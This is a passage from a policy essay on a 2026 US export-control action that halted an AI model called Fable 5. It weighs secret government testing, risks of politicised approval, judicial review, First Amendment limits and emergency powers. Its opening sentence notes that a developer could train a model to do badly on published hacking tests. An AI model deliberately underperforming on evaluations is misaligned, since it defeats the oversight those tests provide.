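It is reasonable for officials to keep their hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on published tests, and an attacker could learn from them which weaknesses worried the government. But neither could do much harm by knowing how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how to appeal. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carry out the June order, so outsiders lost one of the few ways to judge whether the government's concerns were sound.

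It was not even clear who was in charge, so a company had to satisfy at least three officials. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a clash between Treasury Secretary Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the response to Anthropic, while Lutnick had signed the letter and was leading talks abroad.

### Does the episode count against regulation?

Londoño thinks the episode confirms that approval powers lead to politicised decisions. Before June, the James Madison Institute had similarly warned that a regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power". But Londoño also thinks the informal system is worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration has to give reasons and allow appeals. He asks Congress to set out a process in statute. His evidence therefore supports his complaint about discretion better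 than his objection to approval powers in general.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, says that nobody knows what a company must do to get permission, not even the officials who grant it (*What Should Be Done*, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). With no standard to comply with, a developer can only negotiate.

Just Security sees a wider pattern of the administration using its control of access to something valuable to reward allies and punish enemies. Large companies may accept this if they expect to be among the trusted partners. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of what could happen in secret. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family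 had invested. The Center accepts, however, that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

The strongest argument for legislation is that the government didn't need an AI law to act. It used a general export law, which it could have used even if Congress had rejected every AI bill. Leaving AI unregulated protects developers from officials only if officials have no other way to stop them. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process.

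However, a new AI law could simply add to the powers officials already have. Unless Congress also limited export controls, an administration that couldn't prove its case under the new law could go back to using them. The Center for American Progress therefore asks that disclosure and judicial review apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use. This is the most important item on its list, because without it officials could easily avoid the other safeguards.

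The risk of abuse also depends on the form of the power. Officials who issue licenses can punish a company by not acting on its application. If the law instead lets a developer proceed unless the government blocks it, officials must issue an order to stop it, and the company can challenge that order. The worry about abuse is therefore a stronger argument against case-by-case licensing than against a power to block models on proof of danger. It is much weaker against disclosure duties, which officials can enforce selectively but can't easily use to keep a product off the market.

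### Safeguards against abuse

*Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis by Mark and Scher (2025), draws four requirements from Supreme Court cases on licensing speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), one of these cases, a state required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The Court struck the system down, partly because a cinema owner had to go to court and prove that the film was lawful. American administrative law also requires agencies to give reasons, and a court can overturn a rule that an agency hasn't adequately explained.

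| Safeguard | Fable 5 in June | What an AI law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No public standard | A list of dangers, with a published threshold for each |
| Reasons | No specific concern in the letter | Written reasons, with secret details in a separate part |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | Expiry within weeks unless officials renew the order with evidence |
| Judicial review | Private negotiations | A hearing before a judge within days |
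| Burden of proof | Anthropic had to satisfy the government | The government has to show the danger |

The result in June could have been different if Commerce had borne the burden of proving that Amazon's technique gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Commerce would have needed other evidence to win. It could have shown any secret evidence to a judge in private, as the government already does in some national security cases.

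Export law makes that kind of challenge difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, so an AI law would need to specify how much evidence judges should demand.

Safeguards also depend on the people who do the testing. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for designing the new tests. Judges can't run those tests themselves, so if officials can dismiss testers for unwelcome findings or stop them from publishing, a court may see only the evidence that suits the government.

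### Limits from the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or model output is speech, so it is unsettled whether this protection covers AI models.

Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's training algorithms but not its weights. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. Lower courts sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. The appeals court didn't extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine can use. Mark and Scher compare training algorithms to source code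 and weights to object code. They also expect courts to protect the text a person produces with a model, much as they protect what someone writes with any other tool.

Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive. Courts apply a moderate test to content-neutral rules and a much stricter one to rules that target what someone says. A requirement to contain a model during testing would probably face the moderate test. A ban on giving instructions for biological weapons targets content, but the government could argue that it is narrow and serves a compelling interest. In 2010, the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was near.

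A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing courts to block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A lower court blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI researchers have no equivalent of a nuclear test to show a judge, so an argument based on forecasts would probably fail.

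These limits work only when somebody can see the restriction and sue. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly require political changes to a model as a condition of release. A court would surely strike down a published rule against criticising the president, but a private request might succeed because the company would want its approval and its users would never learn why the model's answers had changed. Publishing every condition officials attach to a release would therefore protect free speech better than another general statement that the First Amendment applies.

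### Acting quickly in an emergency

The safeguards on federal rulemaking take time. Under the normal process that Mark and Scher describe for important rules, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review the draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts 210 to 240 days, plus the time to write the rule. Open-weight models have recently needed only six or seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so by the time the rule applied, anyone might be able to download a model with the ability that prompted the rule.

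Congress could avoid most of this delay by putting the main criteria in the statute, exempting urgent changes from White House review, and letting the agency update its technical tests quickly. Agencies can already skip public comment for good cause. A federal court allowed this for a 2003 rule that revoked the flying certificates of people the government considered security risks, even though the attacks that prompted the rule had happened in 2001.

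An emergency order has to be faster still, but how fast depends on how the company is releasing the model. Waiting two days for a judge exposes the public to two more days of use if the model is hosted, but may be too long if the developer is about to publish the weights. Anthropic's draft bill would have required a court's permission before officials shut down any model. A law could instead require permission only for hosted models, and let officials delay the publication of weights first and justify the delay afterwards. It would still need an exception for a hosted model that was already being used in an attack.

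If officials can act before a hearing, the hearing has to come soon afterward. The FRONTIER Act would let a provisional order last for up to 45 days. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so the government could have imposed the same shutdown under that bill without a final order. Requiring a hearing within three or four days would still let officials act at once, and a mistaken or vindictive order would do much less harm.
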